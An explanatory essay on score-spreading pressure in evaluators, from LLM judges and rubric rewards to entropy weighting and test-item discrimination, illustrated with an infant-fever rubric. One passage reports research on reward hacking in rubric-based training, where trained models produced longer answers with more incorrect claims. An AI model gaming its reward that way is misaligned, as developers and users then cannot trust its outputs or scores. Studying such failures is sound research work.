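# When an evaluator rewarded for finding differences finds ones that do not matter

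## What evaluators do and why they are asked to spread scores

An evaluator is anything that assigns scores or preferences. Examples include a school exam, a formula that compares a machine translation with a human one, a person who grades essays, and a language model that rates another model's answers. People use evaluators to choose between candidates and to track progress. Developers of language models also train models on the scores, so a model gradually produces more of whatever its evaluator rates highly.

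All of this works only if the scores differ. Designers therefore often choose evaluators that spread their scores widely, or instruct or train them to do so, and usually measure the spread by the standard deviation. But the standard deviation can be the same whether the gaps between scores come from something that matters a great deal to the person who asked, something that barely matters, or a mistake. An evaluator pushed to produce gaps may therefore base them on trivial differences or mistakes.

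### Criteria, rubrics and judges

Suppose a parent writes late at night that their ten-week-old baby has a rectal temperature of 38.4°C and asks what to do. The core of a good answer is settled. In *When your baby or infant has a fever*, MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, advises parents to contact the child's doctor or go to the emergency room when a baby under three months reaches 38°C. In *Fever*, the American Academy of Pediatrics gives the same threshold and tells parents to call right away. MedlinePlus also tells parents to ask before giving any medicine at that age and not to use ibuprofen before six months, and it suggests one layer of light clothing.

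Each of these points can serve as a criterion, a single requirement that an evaluator checks an answer against. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, usually with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual calculation, in which the score on each criterion is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one by importance. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives every answer a score between 0 and 1.

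This example applies that scheme to four invented answers to the parent. Answers A, B and C recommend taking the baby to a doctor at once. Answer D recommends ibuprofen, light clothing and checking the baby again in the morning.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact a doctor or go to the emergency room now | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Avoid recommending ibuprofen | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
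| Ask the doctor before giving any medicine | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dress the baby in one light layer | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The weights are someone's estimate of importance, meaning how much meeting or failing a criterion changes an answer's value to the person it serves. For this parent, the criterion about the doctor is very important and the one about clothing matters very little.

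In current practice, a language model acting as a judge often fills in the yeses and noes. The judge can score each answer alone, as in the table (pointwise judging), or see two answers together and choose one (pairwise judging). It can also skip the rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, but Gunjal and colleagues found that training on such ratings produces weaker models. On HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best rubric-based method beat this approach by up to 31% in relative terms. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating. Fixed weighted sums like the one above did somewhat worse, and the team calls them potentially brittle.

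### Why anyone wants spread

Without answer D, all three remaining answers satisfy the criterion about the doctor, so a rubric with only that line would give each of them full marks. The parent would be safe with any of them, but the scores wouldn't help anyone pick the best one. Similarly, an exam that everyone passes may certify the whole class as competent without showing how the students rank.

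Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often fail to spread scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and judged 29 saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separate the top models. They add that a valid benchmark can saturate simply because models have solved the task. Training can also depend on differences in scores. A common method samples several answers to one question from the policy, the model being trained, and compares their scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with yes-or-no scores, the model learns most from a question when the answers split evenly and nothing when they all score the same.

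Too little spread also makes rankings fragile. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how well 21 judges agreed with reference labels, after correcting for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, all 21 fell within 13.5 percentage points, and neighbours in the ranking were 0.6 points apart on average. On JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness, the same judges spanned 60.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Part of that drop may come from the two benchmarks measuring different things, but with gaps of 0.6 points, very small changes in agreement are enough to change the order.

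Asking evaluators to spread their scores is reasonable, because an evaluator that gives every answer 0.9 is useless for choosing between answers or for training, however sound its standards are.

### Reliability, validity and discrimination

Reliability is how consistently an evaluator returns the same verdict when it repeats a judgement. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random variation between repeated measurements to lower reliability, and systematic bias to lower validity.

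Reliability is much easier to check than validity, and it can be high when validity is poor. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable. Norman and colleagues found position bias alongside high reliability in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both had repeat reliability of at least 0.95. Each pair appeared in both orders, so without position bias the first position should have won half the time. Its share of wins differed from one half by 19 points for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini.

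An evaluator that stays steady under harmless changes can still miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of versions of scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed how much the claim covered or how firmly it committed. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which way the correct verdict should move. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the stylistic edits but moved on only 31.9% of the edits that should have moved them. This supports asking for more spread, since these judges were missing differences that mattered.

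In testing, discrimination is how well an item or criterion separates stronger from weaker candidates. For a whole metric, the matching term is discriminative power, the share of system pairs between which the metric finds a statistically significant difference. A criterion can be valid and reliable and still have no discrimination on the answers at hand, like the one about the doctor once D is gone. The clothing criterion does separate A, B and C, and a judge would apply it the same way every time, but it puts C level with A and marks B down, although B has the advice about medicine that C lacks. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns of both problems in describing its own training method: a valid criterion can stop being informative once every answer meets it, and a criterion that separates answers well may rest on an unsupported requirement.

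### Differences that do not matter

A trivial difference is a real difference in quality that is too small to matter. Suppose one answer gives the threshold as 38°C and another adds that this is 100.4°F. The second is slightly more useful in general, but this parent already has a reading in Celsius. The conversion would matter more if the parent had a Fahrenheit thermometer, so an evaluator needs to know who the answer is for to judge whether a difference is trivial.

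An irrelevant difference is just as real but isn't part of quality. For example, one answer to the parent may appear first on the screen, or take 200 words to give advice that another gives in 100. Position still affects some judges considerably. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Length has become a much smaller problem, at least by their measure. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. There is more reason to worry about the labels people check judges against. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that see only the surface form of answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections.

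An invented difference is an alleged fault, gap or requirement that does not exist. For example, a reviewer might complain that answer A doesn't give an ibuprofen dose for the ten-week-old baby's weight. No good answer would give one for a baby that young, and a rubric that required it would reward the dangerous answer over the safe ones.

Researchers can test for false differences with a null pair, two answers known to be equal in quality. The cleanest null pair is one text shown twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any preference between identical answers "dark current", after the faint signal a light sensor produces in the dark. In the main study, two judges compared 102 duplicated answers under each of two sets of instructions. They were allowed to declare a tie, and neither reported any preferences. Another judge later reported a preference in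 2 of 102 cases. Judges that are free to declare a tie therefore rarely invent a difference between identical texts.

Answers that differ in wording are harder to judge as equal. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs in which both answers met the same checklist in different words. Three older, fairly small models preferred one answer in 100%, 99% and 26% of their judgements. For the worst model, Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of these preferences came from the order of the answers. It saw each pair in both orders and chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs. The pairs came from only ten tasks. Nobody independently confirmed that the paired answers were equal beyond the checklist, so some of the preferences may have been justified.

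In the same experiment, the best of the three models, Qwen2.5-32B, stopped reporting preferences on the equal pairs when given stricter instructions. But it then spotted an answer that was better by exactly one requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it called many of those pairs ties. If the missing requirement had been the call to the doctor, a tie would have been a serious error.

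### Where the pressure comes from

Designers can encourage a spread of scores by keeping only the criteria that separate the current answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do this with a statistical model from educational testing. They observe that a criterion's fixed points record how much it should count, but not how strongly it distinguishes the current answers. Their method selects the more informative criteria, and with half as many to judge, it came within 0.1 points of a standard training run that judged them all. The method also assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, which the clothing criterion does only weakly.

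Instructions can also push evaluators to find differences. A judge may be told to name a winner, with no option of a tie, and a reviewer may be told to list weaknesses. Similarly, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the rubric writer for criteria that can still separate answers when all of them are broadly acceptable. The prompt also asks for fewer criteria that every decent answer would meet, or for less weight on them. As a safeguard, it gives the highest weight mainly to items whose failure would seriously harm the task, so the instruction to call a doctor should stay in the rubric even if every answer contains it.

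The remaining route is training, where the evaluator learns from a reward that depends partly on separating scores. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it partly for the standard deviation of the scores they produce, with a further reward for each criterion on which the verdicts vary. The paper calls this discrimination, but the standard deviation does not depend on which answers get a yes and which get a no. Separation is a minor part of the reward, since these two terms each have a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a measure of how completely the rubric covers the question.

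*EvoRubric* trains a rubric writer and also selects among the criteria it produces. A frozen copy of the original model first screens out criteria it classifies as invalid. Guan and colleagues then reward the writer for the remaining criteria that distinguish between the current answers, and they retire a learned criterion once every answer satisfies it. A separate list of basic criteria stays fixed, so whether the line about the doctor survives would depend on which list it was in.

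The routes probably differ in how far they can go wrong. Selection can only choose among existing criteria, so it can discard an important one but cannot invent a requirement. An instruction to find a fault can lead an evaluator to report one where there is none. Training could turn the same behaviour into a habit if splitting the answers is rewarded more than describing what the parent needs. How often and how badly each route leads evaluators to neglect importance is an empirical question. Answering it requires a measure of importance that does not come from the spread of the scores.

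## How rewarding spread favours the wrong criteria

For a yes-or-no criterion, a little arithmetic shows what a reward for spread pays for. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share p of the answers meets the criterion, the average verdict is p. The answers that pass lie 1 − p above that average, and the answers that fail lie p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

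p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)). It is zero when all the answers pass or all fail, and it peaks at 0.5 when half pass. Only p appears in the formula, so a criterion's importance has no effect on the result. GenRubric, by Chen and colleagues, uses the standard deviation for one small part of the reward.

Suppose the parent of the feverish baby now has eight answers. All eight say to seek urgent care, one gives the wrong dose of medicine, and four mention a brand of thermometer.

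| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Seek urgent care | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Give no wrong dose of medicine | 7 of 8 | 0.33 |
| Name a thermometer brand | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

A reward for spread ranks these three criteria in reverse order of importance. The numbers are invented, and real criteria need not behave this way. If four answers had left out urgent care, that criterion would also have scored 0.5, deservedly. But the reversal is likely to happen fairly often, because competent writers seldom miss the essential point. Its p therefore moves towards 1 as answers improve, while the brand name's p has no reason to rise or fall. The exceptions are essential points that are also hard, such as a diagnosis that half the answers miss.

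Random verdicts also score well. If a judge tossed a coin for each of the eight verdicts, the variance would average 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. A criterion too vague to apply consistently can therefore look very informative.

When the reward depends on the spread of a whole rubric's scores, a rubric writer can lose reward by adding an essential criterion. If the only criterion is naming a thermometer brand, and four of eight answers meet it, the scores are four 0s and four 1s, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most important criterion is recommending urgent care, which all eight answers do. Adding it at equal weight and dividing by the total weight changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, which halves the standard deviation to 0.25. With weights of 1.0 for urgent care and 0.3 for the brand, the standard deviation falls to 0.12.

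Repeating a criterion, however, does not reduce the spread. Two copies of the brand criterion keep the standard deviation at 0.5, while two unrelated criteria that each split the answers in half would give 0.35. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise criteria that produce identical verdicts, and their main reward is for completeness, which favours keeping the essentials.

### Adding a direction or a significance test

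Instead of rewarding spread alone, a designer can use preference labels, which record which of two answers a person or a model preferred. A criterion then earns credit only if the preferred answer meets it and the other does not. This removes criteria that reward the wrong thing, such as recommending ibuprofen for the baby. But it gives no credit to criteria that both answers meet, and full credit to any that match the preference by coincidence. Chen and colleagues likewise object that rubric writers trained on preferences may produce criteria that separate the available examples without covering what the question requires.

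Deliberately building a pair of answers to test a criterion doesn't fully solve the problem. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) considers pairs made of an answer that meets a candidate criterion and a copy edited to violate it. In its example, the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the criterion requires a check in at least two separate steps. A judge may prefer the unedited answer even though the task doesn't need two steps. One likely reason is that cutting a step from a finished answer damages it. The paper therefore adds a comparison with the best possible answer that violates the criterion. A sound one-step justification ties with the two-step version, which indicates that the criterion is unnecessary.

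Another option is a significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could have produced a difference. This filters out much of the noise that rewarding raw spread lets through, but the result depends on the number of comparisons as well as the size of the difference. Suppose that in each of 10,000 pairs of answers, only one answer names a thermometer brand, and that answer is preferred 51% of the time. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level, although the brand name predicts the preference barely better than a coin toss.

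The test can also miss a difference that matters a lot. If one model fails to mention urgent care in 3 of 100 answers and another always mentions it in 100 answers, the standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.25. That difference is not significant by the usual convention, but a parent would have good reason to choose the second model.

### Criteria that fit a preference by accident

Rubric writers often propose many criteria and keep the ones that work, which makes it more likely that an irrelevant criterion is kept by chance. Suppose each answer meets an irrelevant criterion at random half the time. For any given pair, the criterion agrees with the preference with probability 1/4, because the preferred answer must meet it (probability 1/2) and the other answer must fail it (also 1/2). It favours the wrong answer with probability 1/4 and doesn't separate the pair the other half of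 the time.

Twenty such criteria will yield about five that seem to explain the preference. The chance that none of them does is only 0.3%.

If answers meet the criterion with probability p instead of one half, the chance of accidental agreement is p(1 − p), which is also the variance. Among irrelevant criteria, a reward for spread therefore favours those most likely to fit a preference by accident.

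Adding more pairs quickly reduces this problem. If a criterion has to agree with every preference, the expected number remaining from the original twenty falls to 1.25 after two pairs, 0.3 after three and 0.02 after five. A larger pool needs more pairs, since about one of a thousand random candidates would still remain after five.

Collecting more pairs does not correct for a feature that is consistently more common in preferred answers. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more of what they need. A criterion that asks for three examples may mostly pick out long answers, and so agree with the preference in about 60% of the pairs it separates. Over 100 such pairs, the expected split is 60 to 40, which is two standard errors from even. Over 1,000 pairs, it is 600 to 400, more than six standard errors from even. The larger sample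 gives stronger evidence that the criterion agrees with people's preferences, but the agreement still comes from length. Testing whether the examples matter requires comparing answers of equal length.

When Guan and colleagues trained a version of EvoRubric without its validity check, annotators classed 10 of the 192 criteria it retained as unfounded demands about length.

### Swing weights

A serious argument for giving urgent care no weight among those eight answers comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options when several goals matter. The usual model is a weighted sum, like a rubric score. A criterion on which all the options score the same adds the same amount to every total, so removing it cannot change the ranking.

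Decision analysts therefore use swing weights, which reflect the value of moving from the worst level of a criterion to the best. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote a question that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa put to decision makers in 1976. They asked which group of criteria people would raise to its best level if everything were at its worst and they could raise only one group. Parnell and Trainor also quote Edwards and Barron (1994), who called an older method not "intellectually acceptable" because its weights ignored the range of the options.

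The UK government applies the same reasoning to public spending. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, tells analysts not to base weights on importance alone. In its example of a family choosing a car, safety would normally get a heavy weight, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety does little to help the family choose and should get a much lower weight than other factors.

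This is a good reason to ignore a criterion that doesn't vary, but not to favour one because it does, since a swing weight also depends on how much the difference matters. Parnell and Trainor show this in a grid of importance against variation. A measure that is high on both must get more weight than any other. People have to judge whether a very important measure with little variation should get more or less weight than a moderately important one with a lot of variation.

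The difference between swing weights and spread is easy to see with yes-or-no criteria. If at least one answer passes and at least one fails, the swing covers the full range from no to yes. The criterion about the wrong dose therefore gets its full importance as its weight, although only one answer in eight fails it. The criterion about the brand name gets almost no weight, and its even split between passes and failures does not increase that weight.

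### Weighting by dispersion alone

Some methods weight criteria by how much their values vary, without judging whether the variation matters. The best known is the entropy weight method, which gives more weight to criteria with more scattered values on the reasoning that they carry more information. *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) cites a review that describes it as the weighting technique most often called the most popular in its field. Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria*, connects the idea to work by Zeleny in 1982.

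The method divides each option's value on a criterion by the total for that criterion. It then calculates the entropy of the resulting shares, a measure of how evenly they are distributed, and scales it so that equal shares give 1. The criterion's weight is proportional to 1 minus the scaled entropy. For a yes-or-no criterion that k of m options meet, the scaled entropy is ln k / ln m.

In the fever example, this gives urgent care a weight of 0, avoiding a wrong dose 0.16 and naming a thermometer brand 0.84. An answer that names a brand but gives a wrong dose would score 0.84, while one that gets everything else right but names no brand would score 0.16.

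A less contrived example comes from *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual that the UK government published in 2009. In the example, a family is choosing between seven toasters. The father, Fred, cares most about even toasting, but his daughter Caroline points out that every toaster on the shortlist toasts fairly evenly. The family agrees that the £12 range in price matters twice as much as the small difference in evenness. The manual gives each toaster's score on each criterion, from 0 to 100, which is enough to calculate the weights that the standard deviation would have produced instead.

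| Criterion | Family's swing weight (%) | Weight from standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 | 13 |
| Adjustable slot | 25 | 18 |
| Even toasting | 15 | 19 |
| Warming rack | 15 | 18 |
| Drawbacks | 10 | 13 |
| Reheat setting | 5 | 19 |

The reheat setting, which matters least to the family, ties for the largest weight because four toasters have it and three don't, while price, which matters most, gets the smallest. The Tefal toaster ranks first by nine points under the family's own weights, but third under the standard-deviation weights, about one point behind two others. The damage to the ranking is modest here, partly because the family had already removed the criteria it considered pointless.

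These weights also depend heavily on which options are being compared. Mukhametzyanov compared two sets of eight options, using the same five criteria and broadly similar ranges of values. The entropy weight of one criterion was 0.223 in the first set and 0.134 in the second. Replacing one option in the first set raised the criterion's weight there to 0.249. Mukhametzyanov calls the idea that weighting is purely technical, and therefore objective, "erroneous", although researchers often call these methods objective because they don't require anyone's opinion.

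Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020), in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, also question whether the method is rational. In a simulated choice of a site for a water source, they found that too many zeros tend to distort the method's standardised values. Yes-or-no criteria inevitably produce zeros, and among them the entropy formula gives the most weight to a criterion that only one answer meets, so one answer's odd habit could outweigh everything else in the rubric.

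### Where a shared quality still needs a criterion

The case for giving urgent care no weight assumes that the list of answers is final and only needs to be ranked, but an evaluator often has to do more than rank answers.

The evaluator may have to decide whether an answer is good enough to use. If all eight answers had told the parent to wait until morning, the urgent-care criterion would again have had a standard deviation of zero. A ranking without that criterion would pick the best-written answer, even though all eight were dangerous. Decision analysts guard against this by rejecting any option below a minimum level before they compare the rest. *Multi-criteria analysis* explains that strength elsewhere can't make up for such a failure. For options that arrive one at a time, it suggests a fixed scale whose zero is the lowest acceptable level. The UK government's 2024 guidance likewise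 has analysts discard options that miss a minimum standard before any weighting.

New answers may also arrive later. According to the manual, analysts can delete a criterion on which all the options seem equal, but they should be careful because later options may differ. The manual says this is especially likely when other people will reuse the system on a series of problems, which is how developers use many rubrics. If a rubric had no criterion for urgent care, a ninth answer that recommended waiting until morning would lose no points.

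The manual describes a remedy that keeps swing weighting. Analysts can set each scale by the best and worst performance they are likely to meet in decisions of that type, instead of the best and worst on the current list. The swing on urgent care is then very large.

Training is the most difficult case. Within a single update, the argument for zero weight still holds, because common methods compare each answer with the average of its group, so a criterion that every answer meets cancels out. But the update changes the policy, and the next answers may be different. Suppose the policy starts to leave out urgent care in 5% of its answers. A group of eight will then include at least one omission about 34% of the time, and the omission will lower that answer's score if the criterion is still in the rubric. If the developer drops any criterion that all eight answers meet, a single check at this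 failure rate has a 66% chance of removing urgent care from the rubric, and the policy will then no longer be penalised for leaving it out.

Some indirect evidence suggests that answers can get worse in ways that no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Training on such rubrics was associated with longer answers and more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. The rubrics also had few criteria for what to avoid from the start, so the evidence does not show what happens when a developer removes a criterion because every answer meets it.

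### When rewarding spread is harmless

Spread does little harm when it only decides between criteria of similar importance. Suppose a designer scores each criterion by its importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus λ times its standard deviation. Since the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, spread can reverse the order of two criteria only if their importance differs by less than λ/2. With λ = 0.1, that limit is 0.05. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential and optional criteria differ by 0.7, so spread could reverse their order only if λ exceeded 1.4.

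This guarantee is only as good as the measure of importance. GenRubric uses completeness as that measure. Chen and colleagues found that raising the weight on each criterion's spread from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the rank correlation with expert rubrics from 0.452 to 0.409.

Selecting for spread is also fairly safe when experts have already judged the candidate criteria relevant and similarly important. Essential criteria should stay outside this selection as minimum requirements. A designer who has screened out unacceptable answers and only wants to rank a fixed set once can drop even a very important criterion if every answer meets it.

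The danger is greatest when an evaluator can create spread from something other than quality. Treat the score as the sum of a part that reflects quality, Q, and a part that reflects everything else, E. Its variance is then

Var(Q) + Var(E) + 2Cov(Q, E)

If E is constant, the evaluator can increase the spread only by responding more strongly to differences in quality. If the evaluator can write new criteria, it can instead increase Var(E) by asking for thermometer brands or by writing requirements so vague that the verdicts are close to random. This becomes easier than responding to quality once the answers share the essentials, because they then differ little in quality.

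## Test items selected for discrimination

Test makers chose questions by how well they separate people long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Their usual measures of discrimination are stricter than raw spread because they depend on who passes an item as well as how many do. If candidates answered an item by coin toss, their scores would be widely spread, but the item's discrimination would be close to zero because strong candidates would pass no more often than weak ones.

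### Measuring discrimination

The simplest measure is the upper-lower index. The test maker ranks candidates by total score and subtracts the pass rate of the bottom 27% from that of the top 27%:

D = p(upper) − p(lower)

Suppose 100 trainee nurses take an exam, and one question asks at what temperature a ten-week-old baby needs urgent medical attention. Of the 27 highest scorers, 24 answer correctly, as do 9 of the 27 lowest scorers. The discrimination index D is then 24/27 − 9/27, or 0.56. *Item Discrimination Indices* (Linacre, 2002) cites Robert Ebel's 1954 rule of thumb that 0.4 or above is high and below 0.2 is low.

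The item-total correlation uses all the candidates instead of the two ends. For a question that people either pass or fail, it is

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average total score of those who passed the item, M₀ is the average for those who failed it, s is the standard deviation of the total scores, and p is the pass rate. If 60 of the nurses pass the fever question and average 33 in total, the rest average 25.5, and s is 8, the correlation is 0.46. Test makers often leave the item out of the total so that it isn't partly correlated with itself.

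Item response theory models the chance of success directly. In the two-parameter model, a candidate of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b and slope a with probability

P(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing it. With a slope of 1, someone one unit above that point passes 73% of the time and someone one unit below it 27%. With a slope of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. The slope also determines how much the item counts, since passing a steep item raises the ability estimate more than passing a shallow one. Linacre warns that this can create a feedback loop, in which steep items push the ability estimates of those who pass and those who fail further apart, and the wider gap makes those items look steeper. Software that fits the model therefore has to impose limits, such as a maximum slope.

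Very easy items can't score well on the upper-lower index, D. When the proportion of candidates who pass, p, is above 0.73, D cannot exceed (1 − p)/0.27, as Tristan (1998) explains in *The Item Discrimination Index*. If 95% pass, the ceiling is 0.19, which is low by Ebel's rule even if every failure comes from the bottom group. Tristan adds that the index tends to be low when the candidates are of similar ability, or when the item is far too easy or too hard for them. A low value may therefore reflect who took the test rather than a fault in the item.

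### What low values reveal

Low and negative values are still useful for finding faulty questions. Suppose the examiner accidentally marks 39°C as the right answer to the fever question instead of 38°C. One of the top 27 nurses chose 39°C, and 8 of the bottom 27 did. D is now −0.26, which should prompt someone to check the answer key.

Ambiguous questions also tend to have low discrimination values. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) gives an example from John de Jong, who built foreign-language listening tests at the Dutch National Institute for Educational Measurement. De Jong found an item that separated candidates much less well than the others. When he listened to the recording, he heard the speaker contradict himself. Even native speakers would have struggled to understand him, so de Jong deleted the item.

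A rule that ignored discrimination would have kept both questions. But the statistics did not show what was wrong with either, so somebody still had to read the question or play the recording to find out.

### When an item discriminates too well

De Jong also had an item with unusually high discrimination. He gave his tests to native speakers as well as Dutch students, and on this item the native speakers of German did even better than usual. The recording was a conversation about German politics, which the German students knew more about. De Jong deleted this item too, because it put the Dutch students at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with their ability in German.

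Masters (1988) argues in *Item Discrimination* that a second trait, besides the one the test maker wants to measure, can raise an item's discrimination. If strong candidates also tend to have more of this second trait, they have a double advantage on items that depend on it. A test maker who treats the most discriminating items as the best will keep these items, and one who weights items by discrimination will make them count for more.

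Masters gives three examples of such traits. Opportunity to learn is how much chance a candidate has had to study the topic. Opportunity to answer could mean having enough time to reach the last questions. Test-wiseness is skill at taking tests, such as spotting clues in the wording of the options.

Suppose a clean listening item correlates 0.60 with knowledge of German. A contaminated item depends on knowledge of German with a strength of 0.5 and on knowledge of politics with a strength of 0.4, and the two kinds of knowledge correlate 0.6. The contaminated item's correlation with German is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, so it looks better than the clean item although it depends less on German. If the two kinds of knowledge were unrelated, its correlation would be only 0.5 and the clean item would look better. Selecting for discrimination therefore protects a test against irrelevant traits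 that are unrelated to ability, but can favour items that measure irrelevant traits correlated with ability.

A long test made only of these contaminated items would still correlate 0.92 with knowledge of German, so the damage across the whole group would be modest. It would fall mainly on people whose two kinds of knowledge don't match, such as a Dutch student with excellent German and no interest in politics. The contamination would also become harder to notice, because another contaminated item would correlate 0.81 with the total score on this test and a clean item only 0.55. A test maker who used that total to choose new items would favour contaminated ones even more strongly than before.

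*Undesirable Item Discrimination* lists other common causes of excessive discrimination. A maths question that uses the word "syzygy" also tests vocabulary. A survey question that begins with "Overall" may correlate well with the other questions simply because it summarises them.

### The attenuation paradox

High discrimination can cause trouble even if an item measures only the intended trait. In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen pointed out that the variance of test scores is greatest when half the candidates score zero and the other half get everything right. Such a test divides people into two groups but cannot distinguish between people in the same group. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the history from there. Jane Loevinger named the paradox in 1954. Beyond a certain point, making a test more reliable, in the sense that its items are more consistent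 with each other, makes it less valid.

The effect is easy to calculate for ten items that are each passed by half the candidates, if ability is normally distributed. The loading in the table is the correlation between ability and the underlying tendency to answer an item correctly. At a loading of 1, everyone above average ability passes every item and everyone below it fails them all.

| Loading of each item | Standard deviation of scores out of 10 | Correlation of score with ability |
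|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

The spread doubles from the first row to the last, but the last test measures ability slightly less well than the first. Each of its items sorts people perfectly, but all ten sort them at the same point, so nine add no information. If the ten perfect items had evenly spaced pass rates instead, from 9% to 91%, the standard deviation would fall to 3.2 and the correlation with ability would rise to 0.97, so a test maker who wanted the most spread would choose the worse set.

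Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied to Loevinger that people greatly exaggerated the extent of the paradox in achievement and aptitude testing. He objected to using an ordinary correlation here because it assumes a straight-line relationship. He found that with a measure that allows for curves, the paradox covered a smaller range but did not disappear. Lord also thought that a test should be judged by how well it serves a particular decision about a particular person, rather than by a single validity figure for a whole group. If a hospital only wants to know which nurses are above a fixed standard, ten questions at exactly that level are a good choice, and it doesn't matter that the scores form two clusters.

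Ledyard Tucker had worked out the theory in 1946 and was surprised by how low the best item reliabilities were. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993), Tucker still advised that "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high." That seems sensible for most tests, because raising the loading in the table helps until about 0.8, and many real items are well below that. The paradox is a better argument for varying question difficulty than for choosing weak questions.

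### Checking why an item discriminates

An item with very high discrimination could be excellent or could merely repeat another item. Ferrando and Morales-Vives (2023), in *Is it quality, is it redundancy, or is model inadequacy?*, propose a procedure for distinguishing the two in personality and attitude questionnaires. They treat loadings of about 0.3 to 0.7 as normal and those from 0.7 to 0.85 as high enough to be worth checking, and they recommend always inspecting items with loadings above 0.9.

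The researcher first checks the sample size, because a small sample can produce extreme correlations by chance and the type of correlation used needs at least 200 people. The researcher then checks how well the other items predict the suspect item, since a value close to 1 may mean that it repeats them. If these checks find no serious problem and a single-trait model fits, the researcher looks for pairs of items that remain correlated after the model has accounted for the trait, removes one item from such a pair, and fits the model again. If the two items were inflating each other's loadings, the remaining item's loading should fall.

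In the last check, the researcher correlates the questionnaire score with a relevant external variable, with and without the suspect item. If the item really is good, removing it should lower the correlation. The researcher can also see whether the items with the highest discrimination correlate most strongly with the external variable.

Ferrando and Morales-Vives first applied this to a five-item questionnaire on satisfaction with life, which 1,545 adults completed. The item "I am satisfied with my life" had a loading of 0.95 and was almost a definition of what the questionnaire measured. Removing it only reduced the questionnaire's correlation with resilience from 0.44 to 0.43, and they concluded that the item was redundant and best removed. The evidence is less decisive than their conclusion and mostly shows that the questionnaire could do without the item. Removing a different item, with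 a loading of 0.67, also reduced the correlation to 0.43, and the item they rejected had the strongest individual correlation with resilience of all five. Removing it also barely changed the loadings of the others.

Their other example supports selecting for discrimination. They gave the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory to 743 high school students and compared each item's loading with its correlation with emotional stability. The two measures correlated 0.9 across the items, so the items that discriminated best were also generally the most valid. Most of the students had few symptoms, and the items hardly separated them. The most discriminating items became informative only well above the average level of depression, where a clinician would most need them. Ferrando and Morales-Vives suspect that the clustering of answers at zero inflated some loadings, but could not say how much this affected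 the comparison.

The external check works only if the irrelevant trait does not affect the external variable. Course grades from a class that often discussed German politics would make de Jong's politics item look valid. A test of everyday conversation would be a better check, but choosing it requires knowing enough about the subject.

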